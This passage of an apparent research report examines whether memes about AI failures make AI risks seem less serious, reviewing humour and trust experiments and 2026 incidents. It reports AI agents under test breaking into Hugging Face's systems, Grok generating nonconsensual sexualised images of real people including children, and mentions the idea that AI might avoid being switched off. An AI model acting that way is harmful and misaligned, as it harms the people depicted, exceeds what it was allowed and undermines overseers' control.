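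Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in May 2025 fit much worse. As far as anyone knows, the users who got these replies had not sought them, so nobody needed to imagine a naive user who might get one. Sam Altman parodied the remarks afterwards. He may have believed nothing in particular about AI when he wrote the parody, but that doesn't change why Grok failed or how much the failure mattered.

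A joke can also change what its hearers believe. In *Challenger Memories*, the journalist Jesse Walker recalls that a friend at his high school told him the shuttle had blown up, then laughed and said it was a joke. Walker spent the next hour thinking that the explosion had not happened. News outlets likewise believed some of the forged Google answers. Laineste, in *Take It with a Grain of Salt*, argues that jokes help tellers and readers organise what they know about events. If so, people who know AI mainly through jokes may base their idea of it on those jokes, whatever the jokers believed.

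Davies could accept a few cases like Walker's, since his 2007 argument was about the combined effect of jokes on a society. He would have been less willing to accept laboratory evidence. In *Times Higher Education*, he dismissed controlled experiments on jokes because the setting is too serious for the results to apply to ordinary joke-telling. This worry is reasonable for jokes that friends tell each other in a bar, but less convincing for AI memes, which people often see alone on a screen, much as they would in an online experiment. Such an experiment also would not need to find out what the joker felt.

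## Does joking about a hazard make it seem less serious?

Davies thought laboratories were too solemn for studying jokes. Marketing researchers have tried it anyway, because governments and charities pay for funny advertisements about serious dangers and want to know whether they work. In a typical experiment, one group sees a joke about a hazard, another sees a serious message about it, and both say how much the hazard matters. The researchers assign people to the groups at random, so if the groups' answers differ, it probably isn't because the people who saw the joke were calmer to begin with.

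Peter McGraw, one of the psychologists behind the benign violation theory, has run several of these experiments with colleagues. He suspected that if people laugh at what seems harmless, they may also take a joke about something as a sign that it is harmless.

### Funny advertisements about serious dangers

McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015), in *Not a Problem*, tested whether humour in public service announcements makes a problem seem less serious. They paired each funny announcement with one on the same issue that wasn't funny. In the pair about prescription drugs, one video compared leaving pills around the house to leaving bear traps there, and the other showed a daughter stealing her father's pills. People who watched the funny video in a pair judged the issue less important to solve. A second study, done with a non-profit that teaches young adults about sexual health, found that its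 funny announcements were worse than a serious version at getting people to look for health information.

Julie Schiro, one of the three, then got a different result with the same set of videos in her doctoral dissertation, *Using Humor to "Sell" Good Life Choices* (2016). Schiro showed 491 Americans one of twenty videos each, ten funny and ten not, on issues from teenage pregnancy to heart disease. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether the issue was a problem, whether it deserved priority over other issues, and whether organisations that fight it needed help. The average rating was 5.29 after a funny video and 5.32 after the others, which is practically no difference.

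Viewers rated the funny videos 4.93 out of 7 for humour, against 1.88 for the others, and liked them more, at 5.11 against 4.45. Schiro suspected that this extra liking offset a loss of seriousness, since people who liked a video also tended to rate its issue as more serious. When she adjusted the scores statistically to compare people who liked their videos equally, seriousness ratings were lower for the funny ones, at 5.19 against 5.43.

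That adjustment is open to doubt. People like funny videos partly because they are funny, so holding liking constant removes an advantage the jokes gave. Viewers who already care about drunk driving may also like any video on the subject, in which case their concern causes the liking. The unadjusted scores are a better measure of whether the funny videos left people less concerned, and those scores are level.

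For her second study, Schiro designed posters against texting while driving, each showing a tombstone carved with the driver's last message. Some messages were funny ("#YOLO", short for "you only live once") and others serious ("Be there soon"). In the third, she showed 178 students the #YOLO tombstone and asked each to list four reasons it was funny, four reasons it was serious, or two of each. The fourth compared the ten funny videos with ten heart-warming ones, including one about a man who lives to care for his puppy because he didn't drink and drive.

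| Study | People | What Schiro compared | Seriousness after the joke (out of 7) | Seriousness after the alternative (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491 | Funny videos and other videos | 5.29 | 5.32 |
| 2 | 235 | Funny and serious tombstones | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 178 | Listing some funny reasons, or only serious ones | 5.94 | 6.22 |
| 4 | 81 | Funny and heart-warming videos | 5.03 | 5.55 |

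The humorous version never did better than the version it was compared with. But the larger gaps come from the smaller samples, where chance has more influence, and only the gap in the fourth study reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only barely. Students in that study also didn't find the funny videos reliably funnier than the heart-warming ones, so it is hard to attribute the gap to humour.

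When Schiro pooled her results without adjusting for liking, the correlation between seeing a joke and rating the issue as serious was −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.03). Even at −0.11, whether people saw a joke would account for only about 1% of the variation in their ratings. Her data are therefore consistent with little or no loss of seriousness, but not with a large loss. She warns that most of her material was only moderately funny, and that hilarious advertisements might work differently.

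She also tried to find out why a joke might make an issue seem trivial. People may see someone joking and conclude that the matter can't be serious, even if they don't laugh. Or the laughter itself may have this effect, in which case funnier jokes would make the issue seem more trivial. Her first two studies supported the laughter explanation and her last two supported the other, so the question remains open. The first two also only measured how funny people found the advertisements, and people who already think an issue is trivial may find jokes about it funnier.

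### Less afraid, but just as concerned

Viewers of the funny tombstone posters reported less fear than viewers of the serious ones (3.41 against 4.15 out of 7) and less sadness (3.38 against 4.42), but the two groups gave identical ratings of how serious a problem texting while driving is. People can apparently laugh at a danger and feel calmer about it for the moment, yet still believe it is serious. Those who worry that AI memes dull alarm could mean that the memes make people less afraid or that they make people judge the danger less serious. In this study, only the feelings differed.

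The judgement may have stayed the same because these people already knew the hazard well. 99% of them admitted to checking or sending texts while driving, and most probably knew it was dangerous before they saw a poster. Most people have had less time to form a view of AI, so a joke might shift their judgement more easily.

Joking about a danger may also affect what people do about it. In the study where students listed reasons, Schiro offered them information about phone apps that discourage texting at the wheel. Of those who had listed only serious reasons, 68% accepted, against 49% of those who had listed some funny ones. That is a big difference in a choice the students actually made. But about a third of each group agreed to sign a pledge against texting at the wheel. Every student also had to list reasons, so the difference may have arisen because thinking for several minutes about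 why the poster was serious made some students more concerned, while joking had no effect on the others. Schiro calls her conclusions from this study "tentative at best".

### Complaints that end in "#lol"

AI memes are more like complaints about a faulty product than like advertising. *Humorous Complaining* (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015) reports six studies of what people gain and lose by making a complaint funny. In the largest experiment, 1,214 Facebook users imagined that a close friend studying in Italy had posted a complaint. The complaint was one of 37 that students had written earlier, and it ended with either a laughing face and "#lol" or an angry face and "#ugh". The wording was otherwise the same.

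If a thousand people had read each version, about 430 would have "liked" the post with the laughing face and about 370 the one with the angry face. About 40 readers of the laughing version would have commented with sympathy or concern, compared with 90 readers of the angry version. About 120 would have sent a private message to check that the friend was all right, compared with 160. The laughing face and hashtag thus more than halved the number of people who voiced concern in a comment, but they changed the behaviour of only about five in every hundred readers, because more than nine in ten wouldn't have written such a comment in either case. Reporting only one of these comparisons can make the effect sound huge or negligible.

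According to McGraw and his colleagues, readers offered less sympathy because the joke made the problem seem harmless. On a five-point scale of harmlessness, the laughing posts scored 3.96 and the angry ones 3.18. But the scale's questions were about the post's tone, such as whether it seemed playful or serious, so the scores may show little more than that readers recognised a joke. Readers may also have been right to worry less, because a friend who writes "#lol" about her own trouble is telling people she can cope with it. A stranger who laughs at a chatbot's advice on snake bites hasn't been bitten, so the joke isn't evidence that the harm is manageable.

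Another experiment tested whether people who joke in a complaint get less help from the business. McGraw and his colleagues asked 105 people to imagine that they managed several restaurants and to read two complaints, one joking and one serious. One of the joking complaints compared an overcooked steak to hockey pucks. 40% of the participants gave priority to the joking complaint. On average, participants rated how hard they would try to make amends at 3.75 out of 7 for the joking complaint and 4.17 for the serious one. That gap is about two-fifths of the usual spread in people's answers, so many participants will have gone against the trend.

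Real managers also notice how many people are laughing. After United Airlines refused to pay for his damaged guitar, the musician Dave Carroll wrote a comic song, "United Breaks Guitars". Millions of people watched the video, which became a public relations disaster for the airline. Google's staff likewise hurried to remove the AI Overviews that had become memes. In the restaurant experiment, neither complaint had an audience, so it measured how much a joke weakens a complaint when it brings no extra attention. Popular memes usually do bring extra attention.

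### What jokes gain

McGraw and colleagues also measured the extra attention that funny complaints get. They had 75 students in Milan post a complaint on their own Facebook pages, and told some to be funny and others to be serious. The funny complaints got an average of 9.07 likes and the serious ones 5.59, though both kinds got about five comments. Students in Colorado who later read the posts remembered more of the funny ones and said they would be slightly more likely to share them (2.63 against 2.42 out of 7).

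The last study in *Humorous Complaining* comes closest to AI memes because its jokes were all about one faulty product and weren't written for a campaign or an experiment. Haribo's sugar-free gummy bears can act as a laxative, and customers have described the effects in one-star Amazon reviews, some of them very funny. McGraw and his colleagues collected 46 short reviews and had 334 people rate them. Each person answered one question about every review.

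The funnier a review was, the less willing people were to compensate the customer (a correlation of −0.60) or sympathise with a friend who had written it (−0.42), which matches the other experiments. But people also thought the funnier reviews described a worse product failure (0.43), and Amazon users had more often marked them as helpful (0.46). Readers could apparently feel little need to comfort the customer and still conclude that something was badly wrong with the sweets. If AI memes work the same way, a person who laughs at the glue answer may feel no concern for the user who received it and still trust Google's summaries less.

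These are only correlations. A worse evening probably makes a funnier story, and some users may have clicked "helpful" to thank the writer for a laugh. Still, the gummy bear reviews suggest that "seriousness" covers two separate responses, sympathy for the victim and distrust of the product, and that a joke may lower one while raising the other.

Few people who write such jokes seem to intend them as warnings. In an earlier study in *Humorous Complaining*, Facebook users explained why they had posted their latest complaint. Only 6% of the joking complaints were attempts to warn others, compared with 27% of the serious ones. This supports Sarkar's doubts about inferring beliefs from jokes, though Trifunović and colleagues could still be right that jokes can warn people unintentionally.

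### "Just a joke"

People can also enjoy a funny message but dismiss its point as "just a joke". Schiro describes an experiment in which Nabi and colleagues (2007) had people listen to either stand-up comedy or serious commentary on issues such as gun control. Immediately afterwards, the two were about equally persuasive. One explanation is that listeners discounted the comedy but also silently argued with it less while they were enjoying themselves, and these effects cancelled out.

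A week later, there was partial evidence that the comedy had become the more persuasive of the two. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. A person hears a claim along with a reason to ignore it, such as the fact that a comedian made it, and over time forgets the reason faster than the claim. Someone who laughed off the glue answer in 2024 might remember a year later that Google's AI had told people to eat glue, but forget why it hadn't bothered them. This would work against Gwern's expectation that repeated laughter makes people permanently treat a behaviour as a joke. But one partial result after one week is weak evidence, and it concerned political arguments, not hazards.

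The sleeper effect also requires people to remember the claim. Advertising researchers have often found that audiences remember a joke and forget the product, especially if the two have little to do with each other. This is more likely to happen with some AI failures than others. The joke in the glue screenshot is the fault itself, so it is hard to remember one without the other. But someone could easily remember the name "MechaHitler" without knowing that Grok had posted antisemitic tropes.

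An experiment by Moyer-Gusé and colleagues (2011) offers clearer evidence that humour can make a hazard seem less serious. Schiro reports that humour made the consequences of unprotected sex seem more trivial. But she also lists the experiment among those in which humour's good and bad effects on persuasion seemed to cancel out, as they did in most of her own studies.

Some researchers see a lower sense of threat as an advantage. People sometimes turn away from a message because it frightens them, and Schiro cites work suggesting that a joke can make a danger feel safe enough to think about. Humor can also affect reactance, the urge to push back against a message that seems to tell one what to do. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* reports that humorous appeals reduce reactance to the extent that people find them funny, but also increase it in a way that doesn't depend on whether they do. To lower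 reactance overall, a joke warning the public about AI would therefore have to be funny enough to outweigh that increase.

### Scientists' jokes about AI

All these experiments were about other dangers. Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues tested jokes about AI itself in *Wit meets wisdom*. They showed people a Twitter conversation in which a scientist had posted a cartoon about AI. The humour was either anthropomorphic (giving human traits to something that isn't human), satirical, or both. A comparison group saw a version without humour.

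Frank and colleagues measured how amused people felt, how likeable they found the scientist, and whether they considered the post an appropriate and legitimate way to communicate science. The jokes amused people, and the combined version amused them most. The more amused people were, the more they liked the scientist and the more legitimate they thought the post.

That last result counts slightly against the idea that audiences dismiss whatever is funny as just a joke, since the people who laughed most should then have respected the post least. But Frank and colleagues measured amusement rather than assigning it, and people who already liked the scientist may have laughed more readily. They also kept the satire gentle because they feared that harsher jokes would backfire. Much of the mockery of Google and Grok was harsher, and few of the people who posted it were scientists.

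Frank and colleagues report findings about the scientist and the post, but none about how risky people thought AI was. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about AI's risks, but their participants read headlines, not jokes. An experiment that showed people Frank and colleagues' jokes and then asked them Hoes and Gilardi's questions would be fairly cheap to run, and would test the effect of AI jokes on perceived risk much more directly than research on posters about texting can.

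### From one joke to a thousand screenshots

People who see AI memes see dozens of them over months, whereas nearly all the participants in these experiments saw one joke or advertisement once. (The people who rated the gummy bear reviews read 46 in a row, but nobody compared them with people who had read only a few.) A small loss of seriousness could add up with repetition, or it could stop growing after the first few memes because people had adjusted their opinion. They might get bored and stop taking in either the joke or the fault behind it. Results from a single viewing can't show which of these happens.

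The advertisements also differ from memes in what people would have seen instead. Schiro compared people who had seen a funny message with people who had seen another message about the same problem, and none of her studies included a group that saw no message. She could therefore show that a joke was less alarming than a serious warning, but not that it left people less alarmed than before. This gap matters for memes because many people who saw the glue screenshot would never have read a serious article about retrieval errors in search engines. The joke could have alarmed them more than seeing nothing, even if it was less alarming than a good article.

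Finally, the experiments measured people's responses to the same hazard the joke was about, but the argument that ridicule hides warnings depends on how people respond to a later, more serious failure. To test that with seat belts, Schiro would have had to show people jokes about minor accidents for weeks, then tell them about a fatal crash.

### Weighing attention against seriousness

McGraw and colleagues conclude in *Not a Problem* that humour helps a message reach more people but may hinder efforts to solve the problem. Schiro found no overall loss of persuasiveness and suggests that funny advertisements can still be worthwhile because of their reach. Both judgements depend on multiplying the number of people who see a message by its average effect on each.

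The complaints on Facebook provide a rough example. Of every hundred readers, nine expressed concern about the angry post and four about the laughing one. The laughing post would therefore need 2.25 times as many readers as the angry one to draw the same number of concerned comments, but only a third more to draw the same number of private messages. In Milan, funny complaints got 1.6 times as many likes as serious ones. If readership had risen in the same proportion, the laughing post would have drawn fewer concerned comments than the angry one but more private messages. Likes are a poor measure of readership, however, because people can read a post without liking it.

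Popular memes may have a bigger advantage than that. The glue post that named Reddit had almost eight times as many views as the one about rattlesnake bites. If absurdity alone caused that gap and a joke raises about half as much concern per viewer, the joke would still have raised much more concern in total, but we can't safely assume either condition.

This arithmetic also assumes that a joke makes people more concerned than they were. Suppose that a serious report about an AI failure reaches 100,000 people and makes 10% of them more worried, while a joke about it reaches a million and makes 3% more worried. The report has then worried 10,000 people and the joke 30,000. But if the joke makes 3% of its viewers less worried, it has calmed 30,000 people, three times as many as the report alarmed, and wider sharing would calm even more. To know which case applies, researchers would need a comparison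 group that had seen no message, which Schiro's studies lacked.

For everyday AI risks, such as bad advice from a search engine, the first case seems more likely. A person who laughs at Google's answer about putting glue on pizza has at least learned that its summaries can be badly wrong, and the gummy bear reviews suggest that people can learn this kind of fact while enjoying the joke. But the total doesn't show who became worried. If an official who could regulate chatbots took a serious report less seriously because of the jokes around it, that might outweigh a slight increase in caution among thousands of ordinary search users.

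## Do silly errors persuade people that AI is too weak to be dangerous?

Some people who laugh at AI may become less afraid of it because they decide it is stupid. Sarkar imagined someone who sees that AI can't spell "strawberry" and so doubts that it can take anyone's job. A person who reasons like this infers from a silly error that AI has little ability, and from little ability that it poses little danger. Several experiments have tested the first inference. There is much less evidence on whether people make the second, and whether the second is sound depends on the kind of danger.

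### What people conclude from an easy mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge AI much as they judge each other. If a colleague fails at something easy, we think worse of them than if they fail at something hard, and we expect them to do badly at similar tasks. Designers of school tests similarly assume that each pupil has one level of ability in a subject and each question has a level of difficulty, so failing an easy question is a stronger sign of low ability than failing a hard one.

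This works for AI only if AI finds the same things easy as people do. Dreyfuss and Raux think people tend to assume that it does. They call this human projection and write it as a formula:

*perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for AI*

λ (lambda) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person projects human ideas of what is easy or hard onto AI. Counting the Rs in "strawberry" is easy for people but was hard for many chatbots in 2024. Someone with a λ of 1 thinks the task is as easy for a chatbot as for a person, so a wrong count makes the chatbot seem hopeless, while someone with a λ of 0 knows that chatbots struggle with letters and concludes very little from the mistake.

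To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured how hard each problem was for adults, then gave them all to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. But ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty.

In December 2023, researchers asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT had done on some of these problems, with small bonuses for accuracy. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and about 65% for the hardest. They overrated it on problems that people find easy and underrated it on problems that people find hard. The underrating matters more for catastrophic risk, which mostly concerns tasks that few people can do.

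Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and predicted again whether it had solved a different, very hard one. The regression results imply that they lowered their estimates by about 5 percentage points more after it failed a typical easy problem than after it failed a typical hard one. They also imply that estimates were about 13 points higher after it solved a typical hard problem than after it solved a typical easy one. So an easy mistake reduced people's confidence in ChatGPT's ability to do hard maths somewhat more than a hard one did, but difficulty affected their estimates more when it succeeded.

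The field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux is closer to a silly screenshot. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData.org, answers questions about pregnancy and small children, but it sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real examples of such mistakes. They paired answers that other parents had rated as equally useless, one a mistake that a reasonable person might make and the other stranger. They give the hypothetical example of a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. One bad answer explains where in the car to put the seat, and a stranger one recommends baby food.

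The strange mistakes reduced trust in Dewey by 75% more than the reasonable ones did. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or a link to parenting articles. Among those who had seen strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use it, which is too few to tell us much. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so the strange mistakes gave a misleading picture of it.

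In another of their experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a maths problem to an AI or a human. The best policy was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to humans, since each did better on those. When the AI had a name and seemed to type its answers, 55% of people settled on that policy, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". This suggests that people project more onto a system that seems human, and many memes portray the chatbot as a slow-witted person. However, most of the people who chose badly gave every problem to the AI. Projection can also make people overestimate AI if they have seen it do something difficult.

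### Letters and theorems

Nearly everyone who can prove theorems learned to count first, so a person who miscounts letters is less likely to be able to prove theorems. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 people in 1,000 can prove theorems. One of these 100 miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", and so do 90 of the other 900. Of the 91 people who miscount, one can prove theorems, so a wrong count lowers the chance that a person can prove theorems from 10% to about 1%.

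Now suppose that 100 in 1,000 language models can prove theorems, but that miscounting depends only on how a model receives text, so that half the models miscount whether or not they can prove theorems. Of the 500 models that miscount, 50 can prove theorems. That is still 10%, so a wrong count is no evidence about whether a model can prove theorems. Real models probably fall between these two cases, since newer ones tend to be better at both tasks. But anyone who applies the first calculation to a chatbot will badly underestimate it.

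Researchers call this unevenness a jagged frontier. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an exam in a Wharton business course but failed to count the Rs. Because models receive text in chunks rather than letters, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, compares the counting mistake to a limit of perception. The paper warns against drawing strong conclusions from the mistake about a model's ability to think.

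Cognitive scientists distinguish more generally between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how well someone shows it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to describe two opposite errors. One is reading human qualities into a machine too easily. The other is dismissing an ability because the machine doesn't show it in a human way, or holding the machine to standards that people wouldn't meet either. Lemoine was accused of the first error, and someone who dismisses AI because of the "strawberry" mistake makes the second.

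Some silly errors are better evidence than others, though. People can learn something general from the glue answer, because the gullibility behind it could cause trouble in many other tasks, such as reading email or summarising medical research. But they can't conclude from the miscounted Rs that AI is unable to do mathematics.

### How far the conclusion spreads

A meme about pizza could affect what people think about AI in cooking, in medicine or in everything. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants judged how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then could revise that judgement after seeing how it had answered a different question. The questions came from 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles,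 and the survey didn't name any particular model.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. That counts against the idea that one silly answer makes people think AI is bad at everything. Someone who has laughed at an AI's recipe may have formed no opinion about whether AI could help design a virus.

However, errors affected what people expected on other questions more than successes did. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise those expectations. On average, it predicted a 46% chance of a revision after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. It predicted, for example, that seeing a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a difficult chemistry question, but that seeing a wrong answer probably would. Jokes about "strawberry" invite a similar inference,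 that an AI that fails at something any child could do will also fail at things few adults can do.

People can also be too impressed by a right answer. After Llama-2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics, people expected more of its arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Vafa and colleagues combined people's predictions with the answers of eight models to see which models people would judge most accurately. GPT-4 came first if people relied on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong. It came last, by a small margin, if they insisted on being 99% sure, because its successes made them overconfident. People who see AI mainly through memes see few of its successes, so when they misjudge it, they are more likely to underestimate it.

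One system's error can also damage the reputation of other systems. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants on failures of government software, such as programs that allocate disability benefits. Participants held one algorithm's failure against another algorithm more than they held one person's failure against another person. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to the familiar tendency to see members of other groups as all alike. They asked 300 people to rate how far they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human officials. The algorithms scored 1.86 out of 7 and the humans 5.34.

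These were not chatbots. Longoni and colleagues point out that government agencies get their systems from many suppliers, so the systems probably have little in common. Assuming that one system's failure reflects on others may be less mistaken for chatbots, since rival companies train them in similar ways on much of the same text. But if people reason about chatbots as they did about benefits software, Google's glue answer would also have counted against ChatGPT, and perhaps against better systems that came later.

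### An experiment that found little difference

A more recent experiment casts doubt on how much silliness matters. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an unnamed AI tool to draw simple diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on the easiest diagrams for some participants and on the hardest for others. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

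People bid less after seeing more errors, averaging 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But the difficulty of the diagrams the tool got wrong made little difference. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance and was smaller than Anthis and colleagues had expected.

They suggest that people care whether they can predict a tool's mistakes, even if those mistakes are unlike a human's. People trust a calculator's arithmetic, for example, even though it can't hold a conversation. Participants in this experiment saw ten results, arranged so that the pattern was fairly easy to notice, and then bid on more tasks of the same kind. Someone who sees a meme sees only one result, which isn't enough to show a pattern.

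The easy errors were also less absurd than most of the errors that become memes. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the hardest had seven with a fork. Anthis and colleagues did find that easy errors lowered people's opinion of AI's general usefulness slightly more than hard errors did. In an unplanned analysis, the effect on bids seemed concentrated among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. If that holds up, silly errors would most influence people who know least about what else AI can do.

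These experiments suggest that silly errors lower people's opinion of AI's abilities, though usually by a modest amount and often only for related tasks. All of them measured trust or expected performance, but none measured whether the error had made AI seem less dangerous.

### When weakness is reassuring

Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, and the same reassurance holds for any system that could do harm only by succeeding at something difficult. A program that can't find a weakness in a bank's software can't rob the bank that way, even if it writes that it wants to.

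A silly error shows that AI is too weak to be dangerous only if the harm requires the ability that the AI lacks. Breaking into a company's computers, as AI agents did in 2026, requires skill with code and networks and has little to do with counting letters. People who feel safe because a chatbot miscounted the r's in "strawberry" have good evidence of a weakness, but not of one that would prevent a break-in. Their argument also assumes that later models will have the same weakness, which a screenshot from 2024 can't show.

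### When weakness is the danger

Other harms happen because a system fails. Longoni and colleagues describe software in Michigan that wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud, after which the state seized millions of dollars from their wages and tax returns. In Arkansas, a system cut disabled people's hours of care without good reason. Neither system had to be clever to do this, because the states trusted it with decisions that it made badly.

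Data & Society's *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency* (2025) uses such failures, including false accusations of unemployment fraud, to argue against replacing federal workers with AI. Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* reports a similar warning from researchers and public administration workers, who said that wrongly refusing a benefit can be a matter of life and death for people who depend on it. A mediocre official can make the same mistakes, but software repeats them on a much larger scale. A clerk who handles 1,000 claims a year and wrongly rejects 1% of them harms ten people, while a program with the same error rate that handles a million claims harms 10,000.

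For these everyday risks, the second inference is backwards, and there is some sign that people know it. Longoni and colleagues found that an algorithm's failure could make people less inclined to apply for public services that used algorithms. People seem to have treated a bad system as something to avoid, as Bender and Hanna hope they will treat a silly chatbot.

A system can also be dangerous because it is capable in some ways and weak in others. As AI gets better at its easier tasks, people have more reason to give it accounts, passwords and permission to act. If it is still gullible then, the same fault that once led it to put glue in a recipe could lead it to empty a user's bank account.

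### What surveys could show

To find out whether people infer from AI's weakness that it isn't dangerous, researchers could ask the same people how capable and how dangerous they think AI is. If people do make this inference, those who think AI is weak should worry less about catastrophe, though not necessarily about wrongly refused benefits. Hoes and Gilardi came fairly close to this in their surveys by asking how capable AI was of causing various harms. But that question combines ability and danger, so the answers can't show whether people infer one from the other.

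A survey of AI experts suggests that whether people see AI as dangerous may depend on more than how capable they think it is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked them how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Of the experts more familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals or drives of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Experts who were more familiar with safety terms were also more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Worried experts may read more about safety, so this doesn't show that learning the terms changed anyone's mind.

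An expert can think AI will be extremely capable and still feel calm about it because they see it as a tool. Neither a joke about a stupid answer nor a display of brilliance would change how much that expert fears AI.

### How the jokes age

Katie Notopoulos, the reporter who ate the glue pizza in 2024, has since changed her mind about Google's summaries. At the end of 2025, in *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year*, Notopoulos (2025) admitted that they had improved a lot and that she now used them all the time, though admitting it brought her "no joy". Hers is only one opinion, but it fits the later test in which the summaries were right about nine times in ten. At that rate, a person who looks up ten things a day still gets about one wrong answer a day, though seldom one as funny as the glue advice.

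Other mocked weaknesses, or at least their reputation, have lasted longer. In April 2026, Anthis and colleagues still gave miscounted letters and reworded riddles as examples of what AI systems can get wrong. They cited earlier research instead of running their own tests, so their examples are weak evidence about the newest models. According to VICE, Husk could still bait ChatGPT into giving absurd answers that same month.

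The experiments are also getting old. The maths test used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and Dreyfuss and Raux warn against taking its results as a description of the best current models. Vafa and colleagues expect people to generalise differently as they come to understand AI better. Someone who uses a chatbot every day at work has seen hundreds of ordinary answers, so one absurd screenshot should affect them less than it would have affected a newcomer in 2023.

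People who feel safe because AI is stupid should become more worried as its silly errors disappear. If they don't, its stupidity probably wasn't what made them feel safe. Notopoulos's article is about whether the summaries are useful, and she may have views on their dangers that it doesn't mention. But she responded to a more capable Google by using it more, and many people may respond to better AI the same way. They would then have gone from laughing at AI to trusting it without ever being afraid of it.

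## Did the laughter carry over to the graver incidents of 2026?

By January 2026, people had been joking about AI failures for years, and Grok's outbursts in 2025 had given them plenty of material. If all that laughter had taught people to treat AI failures as comedy, a graver one should have met with amusement or a shrug. Two incidents that year allow a rough test. In January, users of X got Grok to undress photographs of real people, including children. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions instead of only writing replies.)

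### Grok puts strangers in bikinis

*Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV, describes what happened to Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro. Just before midnight on New Year's Eve, she posted a photograph on X of herself in bed in a red dress. The next day she saw that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini. She assumed it would refuse, but nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating, and when she protested, other users asked for more explicit ones. Reuters counted 102 public requests for Grok to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more. Most of the targets were young women, and the others included a few men, some politicians and a monkey.

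Musk treated the whole affair as a joke, although only some of it was. He replied with laughing emojis to edited pictures of famous people, including himself, in bikinis. He also shared a picture of a toaster in a striped bikini and wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing about this one". According to the Free Press Journal, the post had over 8 million views within 24 hours, and users followed it with pictures of rockets, Cybertrucks and historical figures in bikinis. Many of them called the trend harmless fun. Futurism's *We All Hate This* reports that Musk called the affair "way funnier" than the trends other chatbots had started. He also reposted pictures of Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, in a bikini while claiming that governments "just want to suppress free speech", according to BOOM's *Look What You Made Me Do (Cover by Grok xAI)*.

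Images of toasters were not typical, though. The research group AI Forensics studied images from posts that mentioned Grok in the last week of December. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of these were people presenting as women.

This laughter had little in common with the laughter about glue on pizza. Grok had done what users asked, so nobody was laughing at a stupid machine, and the person in the picture was often the butt of the joke. The pictures of the toaster and of Yukari came from the same kind of request, so a joke about the toaster made the feature look like a toy while publicising it to millions of people. The Reuters count works out at about 600 requests an hour, and a newspaper analysis cited in The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* put the figure as high as 6,000 an hour by the end of the first week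 of January. The two counts may have used different methods, and alarmed news reports publicised the feature too. But if Musk's jokes contributed to that rise, they did harm by advertising the tool, whether or not they made anyone less alarmed.

Musk's amusement is also poor evidence that earlier memes had dulled anyone's judgement. BOOM relays a CNN report that he had complained to staff about restrictions on the image generator weeks before, and that three members of xAI's small safety team left around the same time. If he wanted fewer restrictions on his own product, he had reasons to laugh at complaints about it that were unrelated to Tay or Sydney.

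### The regulators weren't laughing

French ministers had reported X to prosecutors by 2 January and called the pictures "manifestly illegal". India's IT ministry wrote to the company. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reports. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and said three days later that X claimed to have stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. A legal commentary from LexisNexis describes Musk as "flippant", an attitude regulators did not share, and calls this the first prominent case in which AI "nudification" drew in regulators from several countries within a single week.

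American officials did less. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating in the United States with "limited government intervention". Ofcom may also have been slower than its dates suggest. The Week says that pictures of undressed women had circulated on X for weeks before a picture of the Princess of Wales in a bikini seemed to prompt the regulator to act.

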